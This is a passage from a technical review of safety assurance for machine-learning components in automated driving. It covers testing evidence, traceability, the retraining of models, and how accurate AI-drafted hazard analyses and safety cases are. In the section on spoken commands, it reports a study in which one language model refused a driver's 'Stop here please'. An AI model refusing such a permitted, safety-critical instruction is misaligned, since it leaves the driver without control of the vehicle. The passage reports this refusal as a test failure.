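Simulation lets a team test situations that are too rare or too dangerous to arrange on a road. It also provides exact labels, because the simulator's data includes the position of every painted line. It makes very large amounts of testing practical. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, compared with more than 20 million driven on public roads.

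Simulated miles support a claim about real roads only if the simulator is accurate in the ways that matter to that claim. For example, simulated rain might produce the right braking distances but the wrong reflections from wet paint, which would make it useful for testing the controller but misleading for testing the detector. The AMLAS verification argument includes a separate claim that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the real one.

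A team can check how well a simulator predicts a detector's real failures by rebuilding some recorded drives in the simulator, running the same detector on both versions and comparing where it fails. Equal miss rates aren't enough, because the detector could be failing on worn paint in the recordings and on shadows in the simulation. The test conditions also have to be close to those in the claim, since good agreement in drizzle is only weak evidence of agreement in a cloudburst. Even an imperfect simulator is useful for finding faults, because the team can try to reproduce simulated failures on a test track.

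A formal proof can cover every input in a defined set, which no test can do. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues describe using DeepCert, a tool that combines a mathematical model of fog with the neural network. The tool can prove that no fog below a certain density changes the classification of any image in the verification set. If that density is higher than the car will meet in normal operation, the team can argue that the detector is robust to fog.

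The proof applies only to those images and to fog as the model represents it. Real fog also hides distant objects more than near ones, and if the model leaves that out, a correct proof may not apply to real roads. Many proofs of this kind cover small changes to pixel values, which may not match anything that happens in the real world. Paterson and colleagues add that the methods can't yet handle the size of many industrial networks. Formal proof suits the torque limiter's one-line rule better.

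### Expert judgement combined with tests

Experts have to judge whether a test is relevant, whether a simulator is good enough and which conditions matter. They can also estimate how likely a claim is to be true before testing, and this estimate can greatly change how much testing is needed.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles without a fatality would show, with 95% confidence, that an automated car is at least as safe as human drivers. Their figure for human drivers in the US is 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The classical method, which ignores prior evidence, requires 275 million miles. Suppose instead that engineers are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The calculation is then:

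```
odds before road testing, at 90% confidence     9 to 1
odds required, at 95% confidence               19 to 1

miles = ln(19 / 9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million
```

The driving only has to roughly double the odds. In this method, called conservative Bayesian inference, the engineers state only what they can justify, here the 90%, and the calculation assumes the least favourable case for everything else. It assigns the remaining 10% to a car only just worse than human drivers, which is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect by driving.

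If the engineers are only 10% confident, the same method requires 476 million miles. This one judgement changes the requirement almost sevenfold, so experts under pressure to release a car have a reason to prefer 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be safe. They also think a high figure may be easier to justify if a simple safety subsystem without machine learning backs up the trained parts. The engineers must not base their 90% on road miles that they will also count in the test.

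A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that this apparently neutral choice adds unjustified assumptions and can lead to dangerously optimistic results when failures are rare. In an example from Zhao and colleagues with one fatality and a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, the uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while their method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

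### Field data

Records from cars in use include conditions that nobody thought to test. They can support a claim about how one version has performed in one place, but only if they contain the right details.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. It counts each decision, rather than each camera frame, as one trial. An analyst then has to establish whether the decision was right. If the monitor allowed the movement, the rest of the recording may show this. If it intervened and the car stopped safely, the recording doesn't show whether the car needed to stop. The analyst has to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened, often by simulation, so the field data can also have a simulator's weaknesses.

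A log may also record that the monitor failed without recording whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad show that counting all failures alike can be far too optimistic, even though it may seem cautious. In their example, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ decisions without a failure and then fails once. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions, while one who separates the two types needs about 10¹³.

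The difference comes from what the assessor may have believed beforehand, for instance that a good monitor would almost never miss a danger. A single missed danger is then strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never make such an error, no amount of further success fully restores confidence. When the log doesn't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend doing the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the worst result. Their numbers are illustrative and don't translate into accident rates, but recording the types is a precaution that takes little effort.

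Field data also becomes weaker evidence when the car or its surroundings change. Zhao and colleagues consider moving a car with 69 million fatality-free miles to a second city. If the engineers are certain that the car will be at least as safe there, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. At 80%, the second city requires more miles than the first did because the engineers' strong prior belief was about the car in the first city, and a weaker belief about the move has replaced it. The same calculation applies to a software update.

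A new camera, winter weather or a different country's road paint could each make the lane detector's old results less relevant. The team can compare the conditions the cars encounter with those it tested, and restrict the function where they no longer match.

### A spoken command to stop

A small study by Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, shows how test results can undermine a drafted safety argument. They drafted a GSN argument about delayed steering in a car where a language model turns the driver's spoken commands into vehicle actions. One branch covers a model that responds too slowly, and another covers a model that doesn't do what the driver intends. They then tested four models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes speech, passes the text to a language model and runs the command it selects.

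| Model | Mean response | Longest response | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At motorway speed, a car travels 57 metres during the fastest model's average response time and more than 3 kilometres during the longest delay. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not help with the request.

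The 30 trials per model were 30 different commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking, so most things a driver might say were tried only once. One refusal disproves a claim that the model always obeys an order to stop, but it gives almost no idea how often the model would refuse. The other three models' results don't show that they are safe either. Even if a model obeyed 30 independent orders to stop, that would support only the claim that its refusal rate is below about 9.5%. Feakins and colleagues likewise present the results as evidence that the failures exist, not as an estimate of their frequency.

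The agreement scores support very little. The keyword rule maps "Please speed up" to a lane change to the left, and all four models got credit for matching it. The speech was also live, so the models didn't always receive the same words. For "Slow down and move to the right lane", the transcription passed an empty text to Claude Opus 4.5, and the system selected a lane change to the left. That is a dangerous failure of the whole system, but it is weak evidence about which model is better.

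Feakins and colleagues completed a run with one model with built-in reasoning and abandoned another because it was too slow. These results are a good reason to reject both models in this set-up, but they don't support the paper's broader claim that models with built-in reasoning are entirely unsuitable for cars. A faster reasoning model would need its own test.

Even with these results, Feakins and colleagues judged the argument incomplete on response time, on evaluating the models and on monitoring them in use. A separate stop button that bypasses the language model would remove the need to claim that the model always obeys an order to stop, but the team would then have to test the button.

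## Tracing each claim to the exact data, model and test behind it

A test result for the lane detector supports a claim about the car only if the car runs the model that the team tested. The team may train dozens of versions, relabel its images several times and change the test script. Six months later, "the detector passed" could refer to any combination of model, labels and script. The team therefore needs trace links, which are recorded connections between two items, such as a claim and the test report that supports it.

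### The chain and its gaps

For a claim about a trained model, the links form a chain:

```
hazard → requirement → dataset version → training run
       → model file → test run → result → claim
```

A gap at each point can hide a different mistake.

| Missing link | What the gap can hide |
|---|---|
| Hazard to requirement | A hazard that nobody wrote a requirement for |
| Requirement to dataset version | A required condition, such as heavy rain, with no images |
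| Dataset version to training run | Test images that the developers also used for training |
| Training run to model file | A file left over from an experiment with other settings |
| Model file to test run | A car that runs a model nobody tested |
| Test run to result | A pass chosen from several attempts |
| Result to claim | A result from sunny roads used for a claim about all weather |

Engineers have to be able to trace links forwards from each hazard, to find any that no test addresses, and backwards from a claim, to find the model and data it depends on. Sometimes they start in the middle, for example when they discover that a badly calibrated camera put the labels 20 centimetres out on 40 drives. They then have to trace back to find which other drives used that camera, and forward to find every model trained on those labels, every test scored against them and every claim that relies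 on those tests. If the links run only from claims to evidence, somebody has to open every claim to find the affected ones.

Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues number their lane-centring requirements and link them in a table that cites the paragraph justifying each link. An engineer who wants to relax the recall requirement, ML-SR002, can trace the table backwards to see that it supports all four requirements on the component, and so has to reconsider all four. The accuracy requirement, ML-SR001, supports only one. The table ends at the model requirements, so a team using it would have to add the data, training and tests.

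A link can help a reader find a gap in the reasoning behind a claim, but it doesn't make that reasoning correct. For example, the accuracy limit of 0.889 has a link and a justification, yet the paper doesn't show how the mitigations and validation results it mentions lead to that number.

### One complete record

The record below extends the York example as far as a test result. The hazard and the requirements marked SR come from the paper, and everything else is invented.

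```
TRACE RECORD TR-0147

Hazard              H-01: unintended lane departure or collision
System requirement  S-SR001: stay within the safe drivable area
Perception req.     P-SR001: limit on sideways position error
Component req.      MLC-SR003: detect the real lane markings
Model requirement   ML-SR002: recall above 0.910
Reasons for links   JUS-031, version 2

Training data       LANE-TRAIN 4.2       SHA-256 9c41e07b...
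Training run        TRAIN-0388           code 5f2ac91, seed 42
  configuration     train-0388.yaml      SHA-256 17d8b3f6...
Model file          lane-det-2.3.onnx    SHA-256 e2a95c04...

Test run TEST-0912 on 14 April 2026 used code b70e3d8 on the production computer, with library 8.1 and a detection threshold of 0.50. The verification data, LANE-VER 3.0 (SHA-256 60fb12da...), contains 24,000 markings from 600 drives on sunny highways and has no stretch of road in common with LANE-TRAIN 4.2. The pass criterion, set on 2 April 2026, required the lower 95% confidence limit on recall, calculated by drive, to be above 0.910. The component found 22,704 markings, for a recall of 0.946 with a lower limit of 0.938, and passed. The raw output is in test-0912.log (SHA-256 b3387ac9...).

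Claim supported     G-17: on sunny highways, the detector finds more
                    than 91% of real lane markings
Reassess if         model, camera, pre-processing or library changes
Review by           14 April 2027
Author              A. Novak, test engineer
Approver            R. Mensah, safety engineer, 16 April 2026
```

The record identifies the model file by its SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from the file's entire contents. Changing one character in the file produces a different hash. A file name is less reliable because somebody could save a new model under the same name, such as lane-det-2.3.onnx. Before release, an engineer calculates the hash of the model file in the car and compares it with the record. If the car's computer needs a converted copy of the model, that copy has its own hash, and the record must identify the copy that the team tested.

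A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the labels are right or that the roads are representative.

The date of the pass criterion lets a reader check that the team set the criterion before the test. The test number is useful only if the team also numbers and keeps its failed runs. Otherwise, TEST-0912 might be the eleventh attempt, and the team might have deleted the first ten.

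*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, proposes a register with similar fields, including an owner, a review date and the events that invalidate the evidence. For a system built around a language model, the configuration also includes its prompts, tools, permissions, memory and the sources it searches, so two tests of the same model with different prompts are tests of different systems.

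### What survives retraining

Suppose the team adds 5,000 images of roadworks, retrains the detector and saves it as lane-det-2.4. TEST-0912 is still an accurate record of version 2.3, but the team can't use it as direct evidence about version 2.4, the model it now wants to install.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards and requirements | Survive for the same roads; the team must review them if it now wants to claim that the function works in roadworks |
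| LANE-VER 3.0 | Survives if no new training image comes from its roads and nobody used its failures to choose the new images |
| Tests of recall, precision and position error | The team must rerun them on version 2.4 |
| Tests of the detector with the tracker and controller | The team must rerun them, since the new detector may leave longer gaps |
| Formal proofs about the network | The team must redo them, because the weights have changed |
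| Check of the simulator against real drives | Doubtful, because it compared where version 2.3 failed |
| Road records from version 2.3 | Doubtful; they need an argument that the new version is at least as safe |
| Torque-limiter and driver-trial reports | Survive, because neither depends on the detector |

The simulator check is easy to miss because the simulator hasn't changed. But the new detector may rely on some detail of the road surface that the simulator gets wrong.

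*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) gives each dependency one of four statuses after a change: unchanged, needs revalidation, stale or unknown. The team may reuse evidence only if all its dependencies are listed and unchanged. The "unknown" status stops the team from treating an unexamined dependency as safe. Software can follow only the links that someone recorded, and it can also flag parts of the case that the change didn't affect. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes one method that marks parts of a case for reuse, rechecking or revision, and another that relies on people to inspect the results and remove false alarms.

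An update may need only local checks if the component keeps its interface contract, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). The lane detector's contract has to cover gaps in the output as well as its format. Version 2.4 could send positions in the same format but leave gaps of 120 frames, when gaps must be shorter than 94. The tracker would still accept the data, so the car could drift.

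Some relevant changes don't look like updates. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists sensor recalibration, new users and newly discovered hazards among the changes that can invalidate a claim. Replacing a car's windscreen may move the camera behind it, so the safety case also depends on the instructions for recalibrating the camera.

A better average score isn't enough to approve the new detector. Suppose version 2.4 finds 22,896 of the 24,000 markings, raising recall from 0.946 to 0.954:

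```
missed by version 2.3                            1,296
  now found by version 2.4                       − 492
  found by version 2.3, missed by version 2.4    + 300
missed by version 2.4                            1,104
```

If the 300 new misses are all on pale concrete, the car may have become more dangerous on concrete roads even though it passes the recall test by a wider margin. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends carrying regression tests, which check that old abilities still work, from each version to the next. The team should compare the two detectors marking by marking and examine the new misses before approving version 2.4.

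### The extra record for an AI-drafted item

An AI-drafted item needs a provenance record, which identifies who or what produced the item, from which inputs, with which version and when. Here is an invented record for a hazard:

```
Item               H-04: lane centring switches off without warning
Produced by        drafting run 0052, call 18, 9 February 2026
Model              provider's name and version; temperature 0; seed 42
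Inputs             system description 1.6; instructions 3.1; hashes
Prompt, response   full text in restricted archive; hashes
Original draft     "The function may disengage unexpectedly."
Decision           corrected by R. Mensah, 11 February 2026
Reason             the driver needs a warning, not just an expected exit
```

Temperature controls how much randomness the model uses when choosing words, and the seed is the number that starts the random process. Keeping the original draft lets a later reader see what the engineer changed. Without the decision and the reason for it, the record would show only that a machine wrote something. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* also calls for recording the versions of any tools and data the model used, and whether each entry is declared, inferred, verified or unresolved. For example, a provider's model name is usually only declared.

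*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes Constitutional Meta-STPA, a tool that keeps much of this record automatically. It uses a language model to draft an STPA, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions. "Constitutional" refers to the 29 written principles that guide it, and "meta" to the STPA that its developers ran on the tool itself. That analysis found hazards such as an unlogged call to the model, a silent change of model version and a report emailed with uncorrected errors.

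Each run produces a manifest with the model name, temperature, seed, tool version and exact command, plus hashes of the system description and the principles. A separate log has a line for every call to the model, with the time, the step, any error, and hashes of the prompt and response. Eight automatic checks then test for faults such as vague wording, missing confidence levels and unverified references to standards.

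If a check finds an error, the tool blocks the PDF and email versions, but an engineer can still read the failed analysis in a plain-text file and repair it. The engineer can override the block only by giving a written reason, which is recorded word for word in the manifest.

The override accepts any reason that isn't blank, even "deadline", so somebody has to read the reasons and be able to withdraw the report. To reduce the risk of leaking confidential details, the tool stores only hashes of the prompts and responses unless the user asks for the full text. A reviewer can use a hash to confirm that a saved prompt is the original, but can't use it to recover a prompt that nobody saved. A team that intends to use the draft in a safety case should keep the full text under access control.

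### Repeatable results can still be wrong

A good manifest lets another engineer repeat a run, but repeating it doesn't establish that the hazards are right or that the list is complete. Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool three times on an automatic emergency-braking system with each of several models. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced exactly 112 unsafe control actions every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 152 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 53. Despite its consistent count, Gemini's list might omit a hazard that appears in one of the others, and a longer list might contain more padding. No safety engineers have independently scored the analyses, and the counts alone don't show which is best.

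The tool prevents one kind of omission by creating four slots for every action each controller can take, one for each type of unsafe control action in STPA. The model has to fill each slot or give a reason why it doesn't apply. But the list of controllers comes from the model's own draft of the control structure. If that draft leaves out the driver, the tool creates no slots for the driver's actions, and the analysis can still look complete.

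A failed model call can also look like a judgement in the results. In runs with DeepSeek-V3, eight responses were cut off, and the tool recorded those slots as "N/A". It writes safety constraints only for slots that contain an unsafe action, so these eight got none. An auditor can find them in the log, but a reader of the hazard list could take "N/A" to mean that the model had evaluated the action and ruled it out, so "No result" would be a safer label.

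Repeating runs helped Tetteh and colleagues correct their own mistake. An early trial suggested that the tool recognised the full set of risks from AI tools only when its prompt contained all the principles. The effect disappeared when they repeated the trial with fixed settings, and they reported that the result had not replicated.

### Updating the case automatically

A team that retrains its detector once a year can update a written safety case by hand. The engineers change the affected pages, a reviewer checks them and somebody signs the new edition. But the document may describe an old version of the detector for weeks, so a team that changes its system every day could never keep it up to date this way.

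*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Xiaofei Zhao, AAAI-26) proposes a continuously updated case instead. Each item of evidence becomes a machine-readable entry with the property measured, a description, the metric, the value, the context, and a link to the exact file by its hash. When a component changes, the software marks it as "dirty", follows the links to everything that depends on it, and rechecks only the affected part. A release rule then returns Go or NoGo, in place of human approval.

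Zhao's example is a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95, and the team adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. The software calculates the new figure without testing the combined collection:

```
(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92
```

This estimate is sensible for the documents but may be wrong for the answers. If half of all questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the material behind the answers is 0.875. Another of Zhao's rules gives a pair of models the lower of their two robustness scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. Zhao calls this conservative, but the true score could be as low as 0.4 if the pair gives a correct answer only when both models are right and they fail on different inputs.

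In the same example, monitoring after release shows that the chatbot's error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The rule alerts the engineers at 3% and restores the previous version above 4%. Zhao suggests that users had probably started asking about topics that the documents covered poorly. If so, the previous version could be just as bad on the new topics, or worse. Restoring an old version automatically is most useful when the update caused the problem.

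There is still a good case for removing human approval from routine updates. An automated rule applies the same limits every time and can check every recorded dependency. Someone who approves ten changes a day may stop reading them carefully. Waiting for approval can also be dangerous if the update fixes a known fault.

The main objection is that someone has to define "routine" before anyone knows what the next change will do. A rule can also allow a slow decline. Suppose it accepts any detector whose recall is no more than 0.002 below the previous version's. Starting from 0.946, 19 updates could bring recall down to 0.908, below the required 0.910, even though every update passed. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing successive versions as one argument in the safety case for a changing system, together with performance measures that trigger alerts. The release rule should include a fixed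 limit as well as the comparison.

Zhao accepts that some judgements are hard to measure simply, and proposes a signed expert review that the software can't replace. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) divides the work similarly, with automation for low-impact claims and manual review for high-stakes ones.

For lane centring, software could safely mark evidence as stale, rerun tests and block a release. It could also approve a narrow class of changes that people have defined in advance, such as a corrected spelling in the driver's menu, provided the steering software's hash stays the same. People should approve any retrained detector, because its average score can be good even if it has new failures on one kind of road. The same people should approve any change to the release rule.

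Companies already sell tools for this work. Help Net Security's *Edge Case launches Guardian, an AI platform for tracking risk* describes a product that links safety documents to their sources and identifies how design changes may affect risk. Edge Case announced six customer agreements but gave no measurements of how often the product misses a claim affected by a design change.

### Models that somebody else controls

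A carmaker can freeze its own lane detector, but if the car sends spoken commands to a language model on another company's servers, the provider may change that model without changing its name. Tetteh and colleagues' drafting tool has the same problem. They say their manifest makes such changes detectable, but it identifies the model only by name, not by a hash of its weights. If a repeated run gives a different result, the model may have changed, or the difference may be random. Claude Sonnet 4's results, for example, varied from run to run when the tool analysed itself.

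The carmaker can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes in its contract. It can also send the same 200 test commands every day and look for different behaviour. But if a change affects 1% of commands, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing it. The evidence therefore needs an expiry date, and the car needs a safe response that doesn't depend on the remote model.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends stating the model version and conditions for which a safety case holds, and the events that require a new assessment. Otherwise, the argument can become outdated without anyone noticing. Customers can't reliably apply those limits if they can't tell when the version changes.

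People outside an AI company have a further problem. They may read a safety report about "Model 4.5" without being able to confirm that the company tested the model it now sells under that name. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, proposes three steps:

- The developer publishes a hash with every version it deploys, and runs the model in a way that gives the same output for the same input.
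- It runs the safety tests on protected hardware that keeps complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and signed proof of what ran.
- It places a copy of the deployed model in escrow, to be released under conditions fixed in advance, so that outsiders can eventually check the hash and transcripts.

Tang, who helped to set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, compares the published hash with those that identify the components of an operating system.

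The second step has a recent precedent. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in which outside evaluators tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights and without showing Google their questions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) explains the underlying method, remote attestation, in which a secure chip measures the software as it loads and signs the measurements with a key that nobody can extract. An outsider can then check which software ran.

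According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides in the pilot had to approve the code before the encrypted questions and weights entered the protected machine. But outsiders still had to trust Google in part, because the evaluators couldn't inspect all of its code, nobody outside the company could reproduce the machine's system software, and Google's own services signed and verified the proof.

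Proof of which code ran also doesn't establish that Google's customers get the same weights. Tang's published hash would address that, but users of a remote service can't calculate the hash of a model on someone else's computer. The escrow copy would allow a check later, perhaps only after public models had overtaken the old one on every tracked risk. That might expose a false report, but too late to help anyone deciding whether to use the model now. Tang suggests zero-knowledge proofs for the period before release, which show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing its weights.

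More simply, a carmaker can let an assessor choose a finished car, calculate the hash of its lane detector and compare it with the hash in the trace record.

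## How accurate AI-drafted safety material is

A provenance record identifies the tool that drafted a hazard description and the engineer who approved it. A team also needs to know how often such drafts are wrong, and in what way, to decide how carefully the engineer must review them. Researchers have measured how well language models rate known hazards and how closely AI-drafted arguments resemble human ones, but they have much less evidence about the hazards that drafts leave out.

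### Rating hazards under ISO 26262

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on HARA, the automotive hazard analysis. The test used 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about one malfunction, unintended drive force or torque. The cases differ in the manoeuvre, the road, the weather, the speeds and who is nearby. Certified safety engineers wrote the originals in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case separately and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

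A model first had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. It then had to rate three things, with a higher number always being worse:

- severity (S), or how badly people could be hurt;
- exposure (E), or how often the situation arises;
- controllability (C), or how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

ISO 26262 has a table that converts these ratings into an ASIL. As long as none of them is zero, adding the numbers gives the same answer: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. In one of the cases, a car is slowing down at a junction at 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead:

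```
engineers   S3 + E4 + C1 =  8     ASIL B
model       S3 + E4 + C3 = 10     ASIL D
```

The model's rating didn't account for the distance or the fact that the car was already braking. Overrating the hazard this way would cost the carmaker money, because ASIL D brings much stricter requirements. Underrating a hazard is more dangerous, since a hazard rated QM gets no ASIL requirement.

Some ratings are much more common than others, so Wu and colleagues report a score called macro-F1 as well as accuracy. F1 combines the precision and recall for a single rating, such as ASIL A, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. Take 100 invented hazards, of which 60 are QM, 20 are A, 15 are B and 5 are C, and a useless tool that rates everything QM:

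```
accuracy            60 / 100                     = 0.60
F1 for QM           2 × 0.60 × 1 / (0.60 + 1)    = 0.75
F1 for A, B and C                                = 0
macro-F1            (0.75 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4       ≈ 0.19
```

Wu and colleagues kept 1,000 cases for the test. With each one, the model received three similar cases that engineers had already completed. In a second round, it also had to write out its reasoning before answering. Here are the ASIL results for five of the nine models:

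| Model | Macro-F1, examples only | Macro-F1, step by step | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 0.122 | 41.5% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.259 | 0.202 | 38.7% | 44.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.238 | 0.155 | 35.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.178 | 0.247 | 23.7% | 53.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.135 | 0.113 | 13.2% | 14.0% |

GPT-5.5's 0.261 was the best macro-F1 of any model, and Qwen's 53.3% was the best accuracy.

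Given only examples, the nine models together rated 14.9% of the true ASIL A, B and C cases as QM. When they had to reason step by step, that share rose to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest rating in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet at least six of the nine models got more ratings right overall with step-by-step reasoning, probably because QM is common in the data and they chose it more often. A team that compared tools by accuracy alone could therefore pick one that rates more of the serious hazards as QM.

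All nine models scored lower on severity and controllability when asked to reason step by step, but eight of them got better at estimating how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous.

On controllability, a baseline of fixed rules scored higher than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Its controllability rule checks only whether the car has a driver and whether the other road user is within a safe distance. On the final ASIL, the baseline scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations, even though its crude rule for exposure did worse than every model.

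### What the models left out of their descriptions

Wu and colleagues conclude that models write plausible descriptions of hazards but are weak at rating them. Their scores only partly support the first claim. The models scored above 0.9 out of 1 in most runs for listing the people at risk, but their best score for describing the chain of causes behind the hazardous event was 0.200. If Wu and colleagues converted their marks from a 1-to-5 scale in the usual way, 0.200 is equivalent to 1.8 out of 5.

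The examples help to explain the low score. The models often named the malfunction and the collision but dropped a bend, a slippery surface, poor visibility or the surrounding traffic. In one case the engineers described a car that speeds up on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. The slope and the distance both affect whether the driver can stop in time, so someone who rates controllability from the model's sentence has lost the information they need. (The scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention a hill, so the model may never have received that detail. It did receive the distance.)

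Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, marked the descriptions. To check its marks, Wu and colleagues had certified engineers rate 180 outputs, and found rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95. The judge and the engineers put the outputs in a similar order, but a judge that always gave one mark too few would produce the same correlations. The 0.200 may therefore be partly due to harsh marking. The ASIL results don't depend on the judge, because the software compares two labels.

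The results also cover only one malfunction, and a model might do better or worse on steering or brakes. Every case tells the model what has gone wrong with the car, so SAFARI can't measure how often a model would miss a hazard altogether.

### Finding hazards in the first place

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, report that AI-drafted HAZOP worksheets had a similarity score above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Invalid scenarios can still score highly because similarity depends on wording. For example, "The valve fails open and the tank overflows" differs by one word from "The valve fails closed and the tank overflows", but if the valve is on the outlet, only the second makes sense.

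Two papers for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, held in York in February 2026, relied on engineers' judgement instead. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used several prompting techniques to draft a HAZOP of a portable water production system, and experts on the system reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety Concepts*, compared hazards, safety goals and requirements drafted by language models with those of experienced engineers. She concluded that the models could support engineers, for example with documentation, but shouldn't replace them. Expert review can catch errors that a similarity score would miss, such as a reversed valve, but how well it measures coverage depends on whether the experts notice what is missing.

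Tetteh and colleagues can't say how many unsafe control actions their STPA drafting tool missed, because no safety engineers have scored its drafts. They also point out that researchers in this field tend to analyse other systems but not the drafting tool itself.

In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. The recurring problems were drafts that missed rare hazards, repeated entries, stayed generic or relied on unstated assumptions. In 38 of the papers, the researchers relied mainly on writing better prompts, which doesn't give a model access to a company's own fault reports and design documents.

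### Drafting an argument from a pattern

An argument pattern seems a better fit for a language model because it already provides the structure and leaves blanks to fill in. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, rewrote patterns as formal rules and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The models could produce arguments that followed a pattern, but sometimes mishandled its relationships. Patterns can include choices and repeats, such as one goal for every hazard, so whoever fills one in has to know how many hazards there are. Odu and colleagues judged the models less capable than human experts and recommended using them only with human help.

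Some of the same researchers then tried a complete example in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (Odu, Belle and Wang, 2025). They chose the component of an open-source driving system that predicts where nearby cars and pedestrians will go. They first wrote a safety case by hand, a diagram of 38 elements, using three of the six AMLAS stages. Then they had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write the case five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a short request.

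| Prompt | Exact match | Overlap in word sequences | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.386 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Short | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The detailed prompt contained the argument pattern and material from the handwritten case, so GPT-4o already had much of the answer. This also weakens Odu and colleagues' claim that a model is much faster than manual work, which can take several months, because people had already done the hazard analysis and gathered the documents that made the good result possible.

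If GPT-4o had scored a perfect 1.0, it would have copied a safety case whose requirements include predicting an obstacle's position to within an average of one millimetre, which is unachievable for a pedestrian. The hazard analysis behind the case uses only the guide word "wrongly", so it doesn't cover correct predictions that arrive too late. The case also assumes that testing found no erroneous behaviour. Odu and colleagues acknowledge that none of Apollo's developers has reviewed their version.

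Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared GPT-4o drafts of assurance cases from two earlier projects with human-written cases. In one set, the drafts contained counterparts for 75% of the elements in the human-written cases but scored only 0.50 for the links between elements. In the other set, the figures were 99% and 0.18. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that GPT-4o captures content more reliably than structure.

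Wrong links matter a great deal in a safety case because they can leave goals unsupported even when every box is correct. In the steering argument for lane centring, for example, a draft could include both the bench-test report and the driver-trial report but attach each to the other's goal.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The formula pairs each human-written element with the closest available drafted one and sets no minimum similarity, so 99% could mean little more than that the drafts had enough elements. The average text similarity in that set was only 0.042. The earlier projects had published only the text of their elements, so Ikhwantri and Marijan asked GPT-4o to add the links afterwards, and the link scores for those projects partly measure how well GPT-4o did this.

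### NASA's objections to the evidence

Two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center had already questioned this whole way of testing. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) examined 14 works and found that eight described a study of how well the method performed. Those studies did three kinds of things:

- quizzed a model about notation, for example by asking how many kinds of element a diagram can have;
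- checked whether a model could reproduce part of an argument, or a list of doubts about one, that people had already written;
- compared models or prompts, usually by how closely their output matched a human example.

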